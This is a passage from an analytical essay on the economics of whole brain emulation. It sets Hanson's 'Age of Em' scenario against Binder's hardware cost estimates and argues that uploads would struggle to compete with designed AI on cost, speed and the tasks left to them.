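Byrnes accepts this argument for projects that aim at complete human uploads, but not for wiring diagrams. He thinks the cortex runs much the same learning procedure throughout, and that neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on it. AI developers would therefore learn little from a complete diagram that they couldn't learn from a small piece of tissue. The diagram would also show the brain at a single moment, so it would reveal more about what an animal had learned than about how it learns. He thinks the main benefit would be a better understanding of the older brain regions that produce innate drives, which might help with alignment.

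Byrnes also doubts that anyone could run a brain without understanding it. He notes that even the fastest computer available cannot run the 1972 video game Pong in real time if it has to simulate every transistor in the original machine. Emulators of old computers are fast because programmers know which details of the hardware they can ignore. If uploading requires the same kind of knowledge about neurons, researchers will have learned a good deal about how the brain computes before any upload is cheap enough to employ. That would weaken Hanson's main reason for expecting uploads first.

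Emulation research probably has little effect on AI progress so far. Binder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. The effect would be larger if governments stopped the development of designed AI but allowed brain research to continue. Uploads would then have their best chance of arriving first, but emulation laboratories would also be producing the knowledge others need to build brain-like AI.

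### Arriving in an economy that AI already runs

Hanson is still interested in uploads. The Foresight Institute's *Robin Hanson* page lists a 2026 talk by him with the same title as his book, and he advises Eon, the company behind the virtual fly. But Eon describes its goal as *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, so it assumes that designed AI will already exist.

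If designed AI comes first, there is no emulation era for it to end. Hanson's uploads grow rich as a group because they enter an economy with plenty of demand for human workers and nothing else that can replace them. Uploads that came after designed AI would find the jobs taken, and most of the new capital would belong to the AI's owners or to the AI itself. Even a short delay could matter. Hanson thought that an economy run by ordinary robots might also double about every month. At that pace, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, which Binder thinks is the least time an upload would take in practice. Growth is unlikely to become that fast immediately, but after just three doublings the first upload would enter an economy eight times larger than the one designed AI had entered.

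An employer who could already rent designed AI would have little use for a scanned lawyer, unless clients insisted on a human one. Demand for uploads would come mainly from people who wanted to go on living, or from relatives and institutions that wanted a particular person. The uploads' economic position would depend on what they had owned as biological humans and whether the law let them keep it after the scan, which would destroy their original brains. Whoever controlled the computers would decide how many uploads could run.

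Uploads that arrived after designed AI could still find work, but they would have to do the same jobs for less. Hanson expected uploads to displace biological humans this way. However, Binder expects the first uploads to cost tens to hundreds of times more than either AI or human workers.

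## What would it cost to run and copy an upload?

Binder's central estimate is that an upload would cost about $40,000 an hour to run on today's AI chips, though his memory figures imply a higher cost. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. Cheaper hardware would eventually make uploads affordable, but it would also make designed AI cheaper. The gap would narrow only if someone found more efficient ways to run brains in particular.

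### Reproducing a brain or matching its results

An emulation has to reproduce everything the brain does at the chosen level of detail, including activity irrelevant to the task. Suppose an upload spends ten seconds multiplying two three-digit numbers in its head. Even at a low estimate of 3 × 10^17 operations a second, the computer running it performs 3 × 10^18 operations to get an answer that an ordinary processor gets with one multiplication.

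AI designers can use any method that gives the right results. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of copying a bird's feathers and muscles.

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* His main method added up the operations needed to model neurons and synapses in just enough detail to do the brain's tasks, which gave a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He also scaled up from parts of the visual system that artificial networks can already imitate, and calculated an upper bound from the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10 per cent.

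Carlsmith called these back-of-the-envelope calculations and acknowledged that the experts who spoke to him may have leaned towards low figures. He was estimating how much computing power would suffice, given the right software and enough memory. The minimum could be lower, since the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's.

### How many operations an emulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out the requirements for two kinds of brain model. In the simple one, incoming signals raise a neuron's voltage, which gradually leaks away. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. In the detailed one, each neuron has five connected compartments with their own equations for the channels that let charged particles through, and each synapse briefly grows stronger or weaker after use. The computer updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times per simulated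 second.

The detailed model needs about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second for a human brain. Schons gives about 10^19 for the simplest neurons. The totals are close because synapses account for almost all the operations. In the detailed model, each of the 170 trillion synapses needs 80,000 operations a second, while the 86 billion neurons together add only 3 × 10^17, or 2 per cent.

Neither model can form lasting memories, and a faithful emulation might need far more detail than either provides. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the estimates from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap: 10^18 operations a second for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for a model of the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10^25 for one that also includes their metabolism. Under the more optimistic of the roadmap's two hardware forecasts, $1 million would buy enough computing for the spiking network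 by 2019. At the 2020 chip prices that Carlsmith quotes, $1 million bought about a hundredth of that.

Binder starts from the detailed model and adds long-term learning, which roughly doubles the work to 3 × 10^19 operations a second. He then reduces this by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Neurons in the cortex fire between one and five times a second on average, so no new signal has arrived at nearly all of the 10,000 updates a second. Between signals, the synapse's variables decay along a known curve, so the computer can calculate their current values in one step when the next signal arrives, using about 100 operations. At one signal a second, a synapse needs 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

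The saving for the whole simulation is much smaller than 800-fold, because simulating the neurons still takes 3 × 10^17 operations and the chips have to pass signals to one another. Binder allows for an overall saving of 10- to 50-fold, and another factor of two from storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which doubles a chip's speed. This leaves the equivalent of roughly 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second, several hundred times Carlsmith's 10^15. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect large savings from this method, but warn that keeping track of the signals could use up much of the gain in large, densely connected networks with high firing rates.

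Once synapses need this little computation, neurons account for most of the total, so the choice of neuron model matters again. A simple neuron needs at most about 40 operations per simulated millisecond. With simple neurons, the whole brain might need only about 2 × 10^16 operations a second before overheads, which falls within Carlsmith's range. Even so, the upload would hardly be cheaper, because it would need as many chips as before to hold its synapses in memory.

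### The price of memory

Binder measures the hardware in H100s, Nvidia processors widely used for AI. An H100 performs 67 trillion operations a second in the kind of arithmetic used in brain simulation, so his reduced workload would need 4,500 to 15,000 of them. But each has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Binder says the state of the synapses takes up 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), while the 20,000 chips in his central estimate would hold only 1.6 petabytes.

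The discrepancy comes from the appendix behind these figures, whose central case assumes that engineers first delete many of the weakest synapses, cutting the data to about 2 petabytes. Even that needs 25,000 chips, and Binder says that nobody has validated such pruning for detailed brain models. It might do damage that appears only later, because the upload might have strengthened some of the deleted synapses when learning something new.

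| What the chips have to hold | Petabytes | H100s needed | Cost per hour at $2 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 20,000 chips can hold | 1.6 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Weak synapses deleted (Binder's central case) | 2 | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| All synapses, in 16-bit numbers where possible | 3.5 | about 44,000 | about $88,000 |
| The same, with the learning variables in 32 bits | 4.5 | about 56,000 | about $113,000 |
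| All synapses, uncompressed | 5 | 62,500 | $125,000 |

An upload with all its synapses would therefore cost two to three times Binder's headline price. Chips with more memory would lower the cost. Binder's estimate assumes that all the data stays in the chips' fast memory, but most synapses are idle at any given moment, so engineers might also move part of the data to slower, cheaper memory.

Even at $40,000 an hour, running an upload for a year would cost about $350 million. Binder puts a senior professional at about $200 an hour, so an upload working at human speed would cost 200 times as much. If it ran five times as fast, the work a human does in an hour would cost $8,000, still 40 times the professional's rate.

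Uploads compare even less favorably with designed AI. Binder assumes that one running instance of a frontier model takes 8 to 16 H100s, so 20,000 chips could serve 1,250 to 2,500 instances at $16 to $32 an hour each. If future models need 100 chips each, the same chips could serve only 200 instances. An instance is not equivalent to a person, and any number of them may be inadequate for some work. But a job that kept 100 of today's instances busy would cost at most $3,200 an hour, less than a tenth of the upload's hourly cost.

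Binder's most extreme comparison is the cost of writing a 2,000-word memo. A frontier model can write one for a few cents, while an upload would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, which makes the upload roughly a million times more expensive. The AI would cost more than this in practice, because the few cents cover a single draft with no research, checking or revision.

The number of chips in the world would also keep the upload population small. Binder uses a forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027. If those chips were used for nothing else, they could run about 5,000 uploads, whereas Hanson's economy has trillions. The million copies in Shulman's objection would need 20 billion H100s, 200 times the forecast stock, even if the copies ran no faster than a human.

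### Five times human speed or a thousand?

Binder thinks an upload on present hardware could run at up to about five times human speed. The computer simulates the brain in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time, and all the chips have to finish one step before they start the next. At human speed, they have 100 microseconds to compute each step. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes about 11 microseconds even at the chip's theoretical peak speed. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds per step, which leaves about 9 for the synapses and for communication. At ten times human speed, they have only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neurons alone.

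Other figures in Binder's appendix suggest that even five times human speed is too fast for 20,000 chips. For each signal, the computer must read and rewrite about 64 bytes of data about the synapse. At one signal a second each, 170 trillion synapses produce about 11 petabytes of traffic a second. The chips can move at most 60 petabytes a second, and only 10 to 30 per cent of that when the data are scattered through memory, as they are here. The upload would therefore run at about 0.5 to 1.7 times human speed, and an hour's worth of its work would cost at least $24,000. Deleting synapses and storing numbers with fewer bits would reduce the traffic, so an upload that can tolerate both could run somewhat faster.

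No simulation has come close to these speeds. The Fudan University simulation ran at 1/120 of real-time speed. Schons attributes this mainly to processors sitting idle while messages travelled through the cables between them.

Adding chips would shorten the calculation in each step, but it would raise the cost and would not reduce the time messages take to travel between chips. At 100 times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and back. Since signals in a real brain also take time to arrive, chips might exchange signals in batches instead of at every step, which would loosen this limit. At Hanson's 1,000 times human speed, however, a step lasts a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres. A hall full of networked graphics processors could not keep up. Hanson's uploads would need compact machines with memory and processing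 side by side. Physics does not rule out such machines, but nobody has built them on this scale.

If uploads ran at five times human speed, they would experience about four years during Hanson's ten-month era instead of eight centuries, so they would have little more time to adapt than biological humans.

Running an upload more slowly can save money, but only up to a point. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's reasoning that halving an upload's speed halves its cost as long as computation is the main expense. But a slow upload needs as much memory as a fast one, so once memory is the main cost, slowing it further saves little. Hanson put the slowest economical speed between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed. On Binder's hardware, the savings run out at roughly human speed, because the upload already needs more chips for its memory than for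 its arithmetic.

A paused upload is much cheaper than a running one because its data can sit in ordinary storage. Binder uses a cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month, so storing 3 petabytes would cost $60,000 a month, as much as running the upload for an hour and a half.

### Copying the data and housing the copy

Sending a 3-petabyte upload over a 400-gigabit-per-second link takes about 17 hours, while sending a one-terabyte designed AI takes 20 seconds.

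The difference in transfer time matters little, because data centres can use many links at once. If each of 20,000 chips received its share of the upload over a separate 400-gigabit link, the whole transfer would take about three seconds. Finding hardware to run the copy is harder, because a new upload needs at least another 20,000 chips before it can start work, while a new AI instance needs 8 to 16.

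Designed AI can also share memory in a way that uploads cannot. A language model's connections do not change in use, so one set in memory can serve many conversations at once. An upload's synapses change as it learns, so each copy soon needs its own full set. Engineers could store only the differences between recent copies, but this would save less memory the longer the copies lived separate lives.

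### Why cheaper chips do not close the gap

These are today's prices, and uploads will not exist for years. If the price of hardware halved every two years, the upload's $40,000 an hour would fall to $200 in about 15 years. It could then compete with a human professional. But an AI instance that costs $16 to $32 an hour today would cost 8 to 16 cents by then. If an upload needs n_U chips, an AI instance needs n_A and each chip costs p an hour, then

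cost of upload / cost of AI = (n_U × p) / (n_A × p) = n_U / n_A

The upload's 20,000 chips cost 1,250 to 2,500 times as much as the AI's 8 to 16, however cheap chips become. For uploads to catch up, the number of chips an upload needs (n_U) has to fall faster than the number an AI needs (n_A), while AI developers are also trying to get more work out of each chip.

Recent hardware trends have not favoured uploads. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, a 200-fold improvement takes about 10 years for processing, 23 for memory and more than 30 for the links. Large AI models, like brain simulations, are limited by memory and communication, but their designers can change the model to suit the hardware. Much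 of an H100's processing power comes from circuits that multiply dense tables of numbers, which is what language models mostly do. A brain simulation cannot use those circuits because its connections are scattered.

Hardware designed for brains is the best hope of bringing n_U down without changing the upload. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits work somewhat like neurons, do most of their work only when a signal arrives. Intel's Hala Point system holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but holding its synapses would take about 1,300. A biological brain runs on about 20 watts, so there may be much room for improvement. But somebody would have to pay to develop the hardware, and if designed AI came first, uploads would be a small market. Engineers could also use the new chips to run brain-like AI.

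### Training a smaller network to imitate the upload

Engineers could instead replace the brain model with one that behaves the same way but needs less computing power. In a technique called distillation, they would run the upload, record what it does in many situations and train a smaller artificial network to give the same responses. Binder is somewhat hopeful because of the gap between his figure for simulating the brain and Carlsmith's for matching its abilities, but he could not say how much of that gap distillation would close.

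If the brain divides cleanly into regions, the engineers can record all the signals going in and out of each one and train a separate replacement for it. The brain's 86 billion neurons each fire about once a second, so these recordings would provide an enormous amount of data. If the engineers can use only the upload's outward behaviour, they have just a few words a second and some movements to train on. A network trained that way would be a simulation of the person, like the language model trained on a diary, not an emulation.

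Binder thinks it might be fairly cheap to imitate the next few seconds of an upload's behaviour. He is much less confident that it would be cheap to imitate how a person's beliefs and memories develop over months or years, because engineers may have to run the upload for that long to see what it does. One year of such data at human speed would cost about $350 million at his price. Collecting it would also put a possibly conscious person through a year of life to produce training data, which he considers a serious moral concern.

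Even with the data, the result would be hard to check. Because brains are probably chaotic, two runs of the same upload would diverge over a year. Engineers would need several long runs to learn how much the original varies, then judge whether the imitation stayed within that range. Ten such runs would cost $3.5 billion.

An employer who only wanted the upload's legal work might not insist on this much fidelity. Engineers could then leave out childhood memories, moods and anything else that didn't affect the work, which would make the network much cheaper. But the network would then be designed AI trained on one lawyer's output, and it would have to compete with systems trained on the work of thousands of lawyers.

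Binder doubts that even a well-distilled upload could match AI built for the purpose. He argues that evolution had to work within the limits of living tissue and that much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. A network that faithfully reproduced a person's way of thinking would inherit those inefficiencies. Nobody has built such a network, and distillation might remove more of the waste than he expects. But what engineers learned about compressing a human mind would probably also help them build cheaper AI, so the upload would catch up only if those techniques worked better on brains than on designed systems. Otherwise, it would need customers willing to pay more for a human mind.

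## Which work could uploads keep?

Uploads could keep the work that designed AI does badly, even if AI is far cheaper on average. The amount of such work depends on how much AI's advantage varies from task to task. Hanson thinks it varies enough to leave uploads plenty of jobs, and that they would lose those jobs gradually.

### Why wood survived and gravel did not

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson looks at older technologies that kept or lost their uses. Gravel still covers many roads, but asphalt roads carry far more traffic. Air-conditioning has displaced fans and thick walls in most buildings in rich, hot places. Wood has kept more of its uses, since steel replaced it in many structures but not all. People still walk, although they have cars and trains.

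According to Hanson, an old technology survives when the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies between uses. The variation tends to be large when the uses are diverse and each technology comes in many forms. For example, he says that technologies whose names begin with A and those whose names begin with G will never drive each other out, because each group is a jumble of unrelated things. By contrast, asphalt and gravel are single materials, and asphalt is better on nearly every busy road.

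Mental work covers a huge range of tasks, and both people and software vary a great deal. Hanson therefore expects software to take over this work gradually, as machines did with manual work. No general-purpose machine ever took over all manual work at once, and people still do many important tasks by hand.

Hanson saw one reason why biological humans might still lose quickly to software. Computer hardware keeps improving and brains do not, which helps software at every task. Uploading would remove this handicap, because brain software could run on the same chips as any other software. Hanson even expected uploads to take back many tasks that humans had recently lost to computers. But uploads would still cost more to run than AI, because each upload needs far more chips.

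### How quickly the uploads' share shrinks

Hanson gave no formula, but a simple model captures his rule. For each task, take the cost of having an upload do it, divide by the cost of having designed AI do it equally well, and take the logarithm. The result is AI's advantage at that task, and uploads keep the tasks where it is below zero. If the advantage follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, then

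uploads' share of tasks = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| m divided by s | Share kept, normal distribution | Share kept, thicker tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.16% |

The last column uses a curve with the same standard deviation but more extreme cases (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). The choice of curve makes little difference at m = 2s but a great deal at 5s. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, found something similar for human workers in a model where machines master ever more complex tasks. If the distribution of task complexity has an endless and thick enough tail, there is always enough work for humans and wages may rise forever, but if there is a most complex task that humans can do, wages collapse once machines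 reach it. Nobody has measured the tail of this distribution for real work.

The uploads' share of income could be much larger than their share of tasks. If m = s, uploads do 16 of every 100 tasks. Suppose they charge $1 per task and AI charges 10 cents. If people keep buying all the tasks in the same proportions, uploads collect $16, or 66 per cent of the spending, and AI collects $8.40. At m = 3s, the same prices would give uploads about 1.3 per cent. So uploads could reach Hanson's threshold of 10 per cent of world income even if AI did most tasks.

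If one AI instance did the average task as well and as fast as an upload, Binder's hourly costs imply that AI would be at least 1,250 times cheaper on average. Uploads would then keep 16 per cent of tasks only if one standard deviation (s) corresponded to at least a 1,250-fold difference in relative cost, and 2.3 per cent only if it corresponded to at least a 35-fold difference. Differences this large are possible because AI may fail at some tasks however many instances work on them.

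Better AI raises m, while more efficient or more capable uploads lower it. Cheaper chips don't change it. A new method that helps AI equally at every task raises m without affecting s. The variation s shrinks if AI improves most at the tasks where it is weakest, and grows if progress is uneven or the economy creates unfamiliar kinds of work.

A study by Hanson and Keller Scholl gives a rough idea of how fast m changed before language models. They used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. As Hanson reports in *Automation*, they found no significant change in the average level of automation, though the experts' standards may have drifted. But the jobs had changed in ways that made them easier to automate, enough to raise automation by about a third of a standard deviation.

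Twenty years is about one and a third doublings of today's economy, so the change is a quarter of a standard deviation per doubling. If m started at zero and rose at this rate relative to s, the uploads' share of tasks would fall from 50 per cent to about 10 per cent in five doublings, and to 0.6 per cent in ten. This is only an illustration, because the study's standard deviation describes reported automation in different jobs, not relative costs. But it suggests that a "gradual" loss could fit inside Hanson's ten-month era.

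### Why comparative advantage does not pay the rent

Economists' standard reply to the fear that a better worker will take every job is comparative advantage. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. The venture capitalist hires the secretary anyway, because an hour he spends typing is an hour not spent on deals. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing because the secretary gives up less by doing it.

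Smith applies the same reasoning to AI. In his example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Using the AI as the doctor would give up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medical care, so the human gets the appointment. The argument relies on computing power being limited and on human brains not using any.

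Uploads do use computing hardware. Suppose the human doctor becomes an upload that needs only as much hardware as the AI in Smith's example, though Binder estimates that an upload would need far more. The upload can produce $200 an hour as a doctor or $100 as an engineer, so its comparative advantage is still in medicine. But the owner of the hardware can earn $2,000 an hour by running an AI engineer on it, and will charge the upload that much, which is $1,800 an hour more than the upload can earn.

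Higher prices for medical work would not help. If they rose tenfold, the upload would earn $2,000, but an AI doctor on the same hardware would earn $10,000 and the rent would rise to match. In general, let p be the price of some kind of work, u the amount an upload does per hour on a given piece of hardware, and d the amount designed AI does on it. The rent r must be at least what AI could earn, so an upload can pay its way only if

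p × u ≥ r ≥ p × d

and therefore only if u is at least as large as d. An upload has to be better than AI at something, per unit of hardware. Comparative advantage may decide which job it does, but adds nothing to the share of tasks in the table. An upload that falls short would have to live on property or someone else's support.

A biological doctor, unlike an uploaded one, has to cover only her living costs, because nobody can run an AI engineer on her brain. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Human wages tend towards the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, or somewhat less in jobs that AI leaves to people. If replacing a worker takes α units and each is worth A, a biological worker can earn up to A × α. After paying for the c units it occupies, an upload would be left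 with at most A × (α − c), which is negative whenever AI can do the job on less hardware than the upload needs.

Restrepo also explains why AI would spread to every job essential to growth. If AI specialised and left some of those jobs to humans, its output would keep growing while human output stayed fixed, and the human jobs would limit the whole economy's growth. Using AI in those jobs would then be profitable. Only work that the economy can grow without, perhaps crafts or hospitality, might stay entirely human.

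Scarce computing power helps biological workers because it gives more reason to leave some work to people who don't need chips, but it hurts uploads by raising the rent they pay for hardware. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that computing power will stay scarce, partly because transistors can shrink only so far. Going from today's 48-nanometre spacing to the width of a carbon atom would increase density about 140-fold.

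Biological humans are not entirely safe either. Smith points out that they compete with data centres for energy and land, as horses competed with other uses of city land, so he favours legal limits on data centres. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to him, adds that AI could finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person. A fast upload would avoid that delay but would have to pay to run that fast.

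### Is brain software harder to replace?

To beat AI at something, uploads need an advantage in software. Hanson tried to identify one in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*. Evolution never separated the brain's software from its hardware, so new abilities required more tissue, which takes up space and energy. Reorganising what was already there often used less of both, and over a very long time this produced well-integrated software whose parts serve many purposes. Human programmers, by contrast, have plenty of memory and little time, so they write new modules from scratch. They limit each module's connections to the rest of the program so that a change in one place does not break something elsewhere.

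Hanson thinks that software written this way "rots". Each adaptation makes it harder to change, until somebody has to rewrite it. He sees little sign of this in the brain's evolved systems for learning, so he expects uploads to do best at broad, stable tasks that depend on many others, and ordinary software at narrow tasks that change quickly. In a company, uploads would manage the big picture while software handled the details. Uploads would also be hard to replace in a group of connected jobs, because minds of the same kind coordinate more easily.

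His contrast between brains and modular software is open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), evolutionary psychologists hold that the whole mind is modular, though they define modules more loosely than Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who made the idea famous.

Language models are a more serious problem for the theory, because nobody writes them module by module. Training adjusts a dense network of connections that both store the model's knowledge and do its processing. Because the network has a fixed size, the same connections have to serve many purposes. Hanson thinks this same pressure made brains so well integrated. The models also learn from human writing, so they gain some of what evolution and culture discovered without anyone copying a brain. When Hanson set out his theory, he noted that people produced a few parts of artificial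 code by statistical analysis of data, and code made this way has since become the main competitor to uploads.

Hanson could reply that developers keep replacing their models with newly trained ones, as he would expect if the old ones rot. But this is a weakness only if replacing models often costs more than keeping an upload. Uploads need replacing too, since Hanson accepts that people become less flexible as they age. An employer could start again with a younger copy, but that copy would lack what the older one had learned on the job.

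He also proposed a test. If he is right, code written by programs should be even more modular than code written by people, and should rot faster. A reader replied that programmers already regenerate such code instead of editing it. But the reader's examples were simple tools that turn a database design into code, so they are weak evidence about code written by language models.

### Gradual progress can still be general

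Hanson's other main argument is that nobody will "invent" general AI. He thinks it very unlikely that one team will find a few key insights and quickly build a system that beats every human and machine at nearly all mental tasks. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that most innovation comes in many small steps. For example, the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. Even AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, was no bigger a jump than earlier ones in computing. He expected intelligence to come from many tools, none of them fully general.

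The best evidence on how AI has spread across tasks since then partly supports him. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. AI improved continuously across the range of tasks, with few sudden jumps in narrow groups of them.

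Hanson was right to expect steady progress, but his conclusion also depends on progress being uneven across tasks. These results show the same kind of system improving at thousands of tasks together, which raises m everywhere. Hanson himself says that technologies that come to dominate usually have "some simple essential commonality", and trained neural networks seem to have one.

His best reply is that the study covers only tasks that language models could plausibly do. It leaves out the work he assigns to uploads, such as running a company for years while keeping track of how each decision affects the rest, so it cannot show how large s is. Work also counts as a success in the study if its quality is minimally sufficient. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) likewise warns that benchmarks are a flawed guide to automation, even when experts build them from realistic job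 tasks, as with OpenAI's GDPval.

This reply is reasonable for today's jobs, but uploads would have to compete with the AI that exists when they arrive. Mertens and colleagues project that AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88 to 97 per cent success by 2030 if recent trends continue, and even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. Hanson offered to bet on his forecast, with the bet's period starting when an upload costs no more than the median human worker. AI could improve for decades before then. For uploads to keep much work, AI would have to remain worse at long, tangled tasks throughout that time, and by enough to make up for the extra hardware an upload needs.

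### Customers who want a human mind

Uploads could escape the rent problem if customers paid more for the same work because a human mind had done it. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind discusses tasks that people prefer a human to do and tasks where they think a human should make the moral judgement. A patient might want a human therapist, and a defendant might want a human judge.

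Restrepo doubts that people would keep this preference if the difference in quality were large enough. He asks whether parents would refuse better medical treatment for a sick child because a machine provided it. In his model, enough extra computing power can always make up for the missing human touch, so there is a limit to what people will pay for it. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a guess that AI versions of such services might cost 5 to 50 times less than seeing someone in person. A customer willing to pay 50 times as much for a human would not pay 1,250 times as much for an upload.

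These customers also might not count an upload as human. Some want a person in the room, and an upload could offer only a robot body or a face on a screen. On a screen, it might look the same as a designed AI trained to imitate a person, so customers would have to trust whoever certified that it came from a real brain. Other uploads might be the most reliable customers, since they would have no reason to think less of a mind for being software.

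Uploads might also keep the work of checking AI. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect human work to shift towards directing AI, verifying its results and taking responsibility for them, because the cost of carrying out measurable tasks falls much faster than the cost of checking them. Verification stays expensive in their model because it takes human time and experience. Uploads could supply human judgement faster and in many copies, but if they became cheap enough to do so, copying would also lower its price.

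Copying could reduce the appeal of personal services too. People value a famous singer's concert partly because she cannot perform everywhere at once, but thousands of copies of her could. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book for Econlib, expected employers to copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. Such uploads might be excellent clerks, but customers who want human company probably wouldn't choose them.

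Nobody has a good estimate of how large this market would be. If there is a limit to the premium people will pay, as Restrepo assumes, the market's share of income eventually shrinks towards zero. If people keep spending a fixed share of their income on human minds, the market grows with the economy. Spending 1 per cent of a $100 trillion world economy, or $1 trillion a year, entirely on uploads would keep about 2,900 of them running all year at Binder's $40,000 an hour, or about 570,000 at $200 an hour. Uploads would also have to share the market with biological humans, who can offer the same human touch without having to rent chips.

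## How far could an uploaded brain be improved and still be human?

Unless customers will pay extra for a human mind, uploads have to get more work out of each chip. An upload's owner can change its speed, copy it, restore an earlier state or alter the brain model itself. The first three pose little danger to the person but probably cannot make uploads match designed AI. Altering the model might achieve more, but engineers would first have to understand brains much better, and the result might have little in common with the person they scanned.

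### Faster, better trained and well rested

Speed is the easiest thing to improve. Engineers can run a working emulation faster without any new neuroscience, as long as every part speeds up in the same proportion. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking each year. He also describes a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the philosopher David Chalmers among others. In it, uploads design faster computers, move onto them and design the next generation sooner, until the time needed to build the machines limits the pace.

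A sped-up upload would still have to wait for people and events in the outside world. At 1,000 times human speed, a client who takes five seconds to answer a question would keep the upload waiting for what feels like 83 minutes. Brains also learn cause and effect partly from the time between events, so long delays could interfere with learning. The upload could pause during each delay, or spend most of its time with a small group running at its own speed, but those companions would need hardware too. Speed also doesn't make each task much cheaper, because the cost of running the upload rises roughly in proportion to its speed.

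Employers could also train many copies of one person in different ways and keep the best. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon noted that a version that works can spread across all available hardware at once. Finding that version requires a good test of performance but no theory of the brain. Suppose a firm teaches law to 100 copies of the same graduate for a year, using a different curriculum for each. At Binder's figure of $40,000 an hour per copy, the experiment would cost about $35 billion. At $200 an hour it would cost about $175 million, and the firm could then duplicate the best copy as often as it liked. The other 99 copies would have lived through that year too, and somebody would have to decide what happens to them. Even the best copy could improve only as much as a human brain can through learning.

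Tiredness and boredom are easier to deal with. An employer could save an upload when it is rested and motivated, run it until it tires, then delete it and start again from the saved state. If a person works well for eight hours in every 24, running the upload only for those eight cuts the hardware time per hour of work by two-thirds. But the restored worker remembers nothing of the previous shift. That may be acceptable for checking a single contract, but not for the long, tangled jobs in which Hanson expected uploads to do best. This method therefore helps most with short, self-contained tasks, where designed AI is already strongest.

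An upload that keeps its memories will age mentally, even on new hardware. Hanson expected minds to become inflexible after a subjective century or two, though this is a guess, since nobody has lived much past 120. A century or two is 37 to 73 days of calendar time at 1,000 times human speed, or 20 to 40 years at five times. Some of the mental decline in old people comes from damage to cells and blood vessels, which an emulation could leave out. The rest may come from learning itself, if new habits have to fit around a growing number of old ones.

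To combine an older upload's experience with a younger copy's flexibility, engineers would have to change how the brain learns.

### Why brains are hard to edit

Salamon said that the human brain "looks a whole lot like spaghetti code", meaning a program so tangled that a change in one place has unexpected effects in others. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), explains how evolution produces such tangles. If an adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only one individual in 1,024 has all ten. The adaptation then almost never works, so natural selection cannot favour it. Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve piece by piece, and each new piece relies on others that nearly everyone already has.

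Yudkowsky has argued that changing one part of the brain can break others, because each region evolved to work alongside the others as they are. Genes have the same problem, since a change to an early gene can disrupt all the later genes that depend on it. For example, a mutation in one of the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can produce an otherwise normal embryo with no head. One upgrade to a brain might succeed, but each further upgrade takes the brain further from the conditions in which its parts evolved, and eventually it may be unable to tolerate any more change.

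*The Wisdom of Nature* raises the related worry that improving a system takes more understanding than repairing it. A mechanic can fix a car by finding the broken part and getting it to work again. Improving on the car's design requires some understanding of how the whole car works, and brains are far more complicated than cars.

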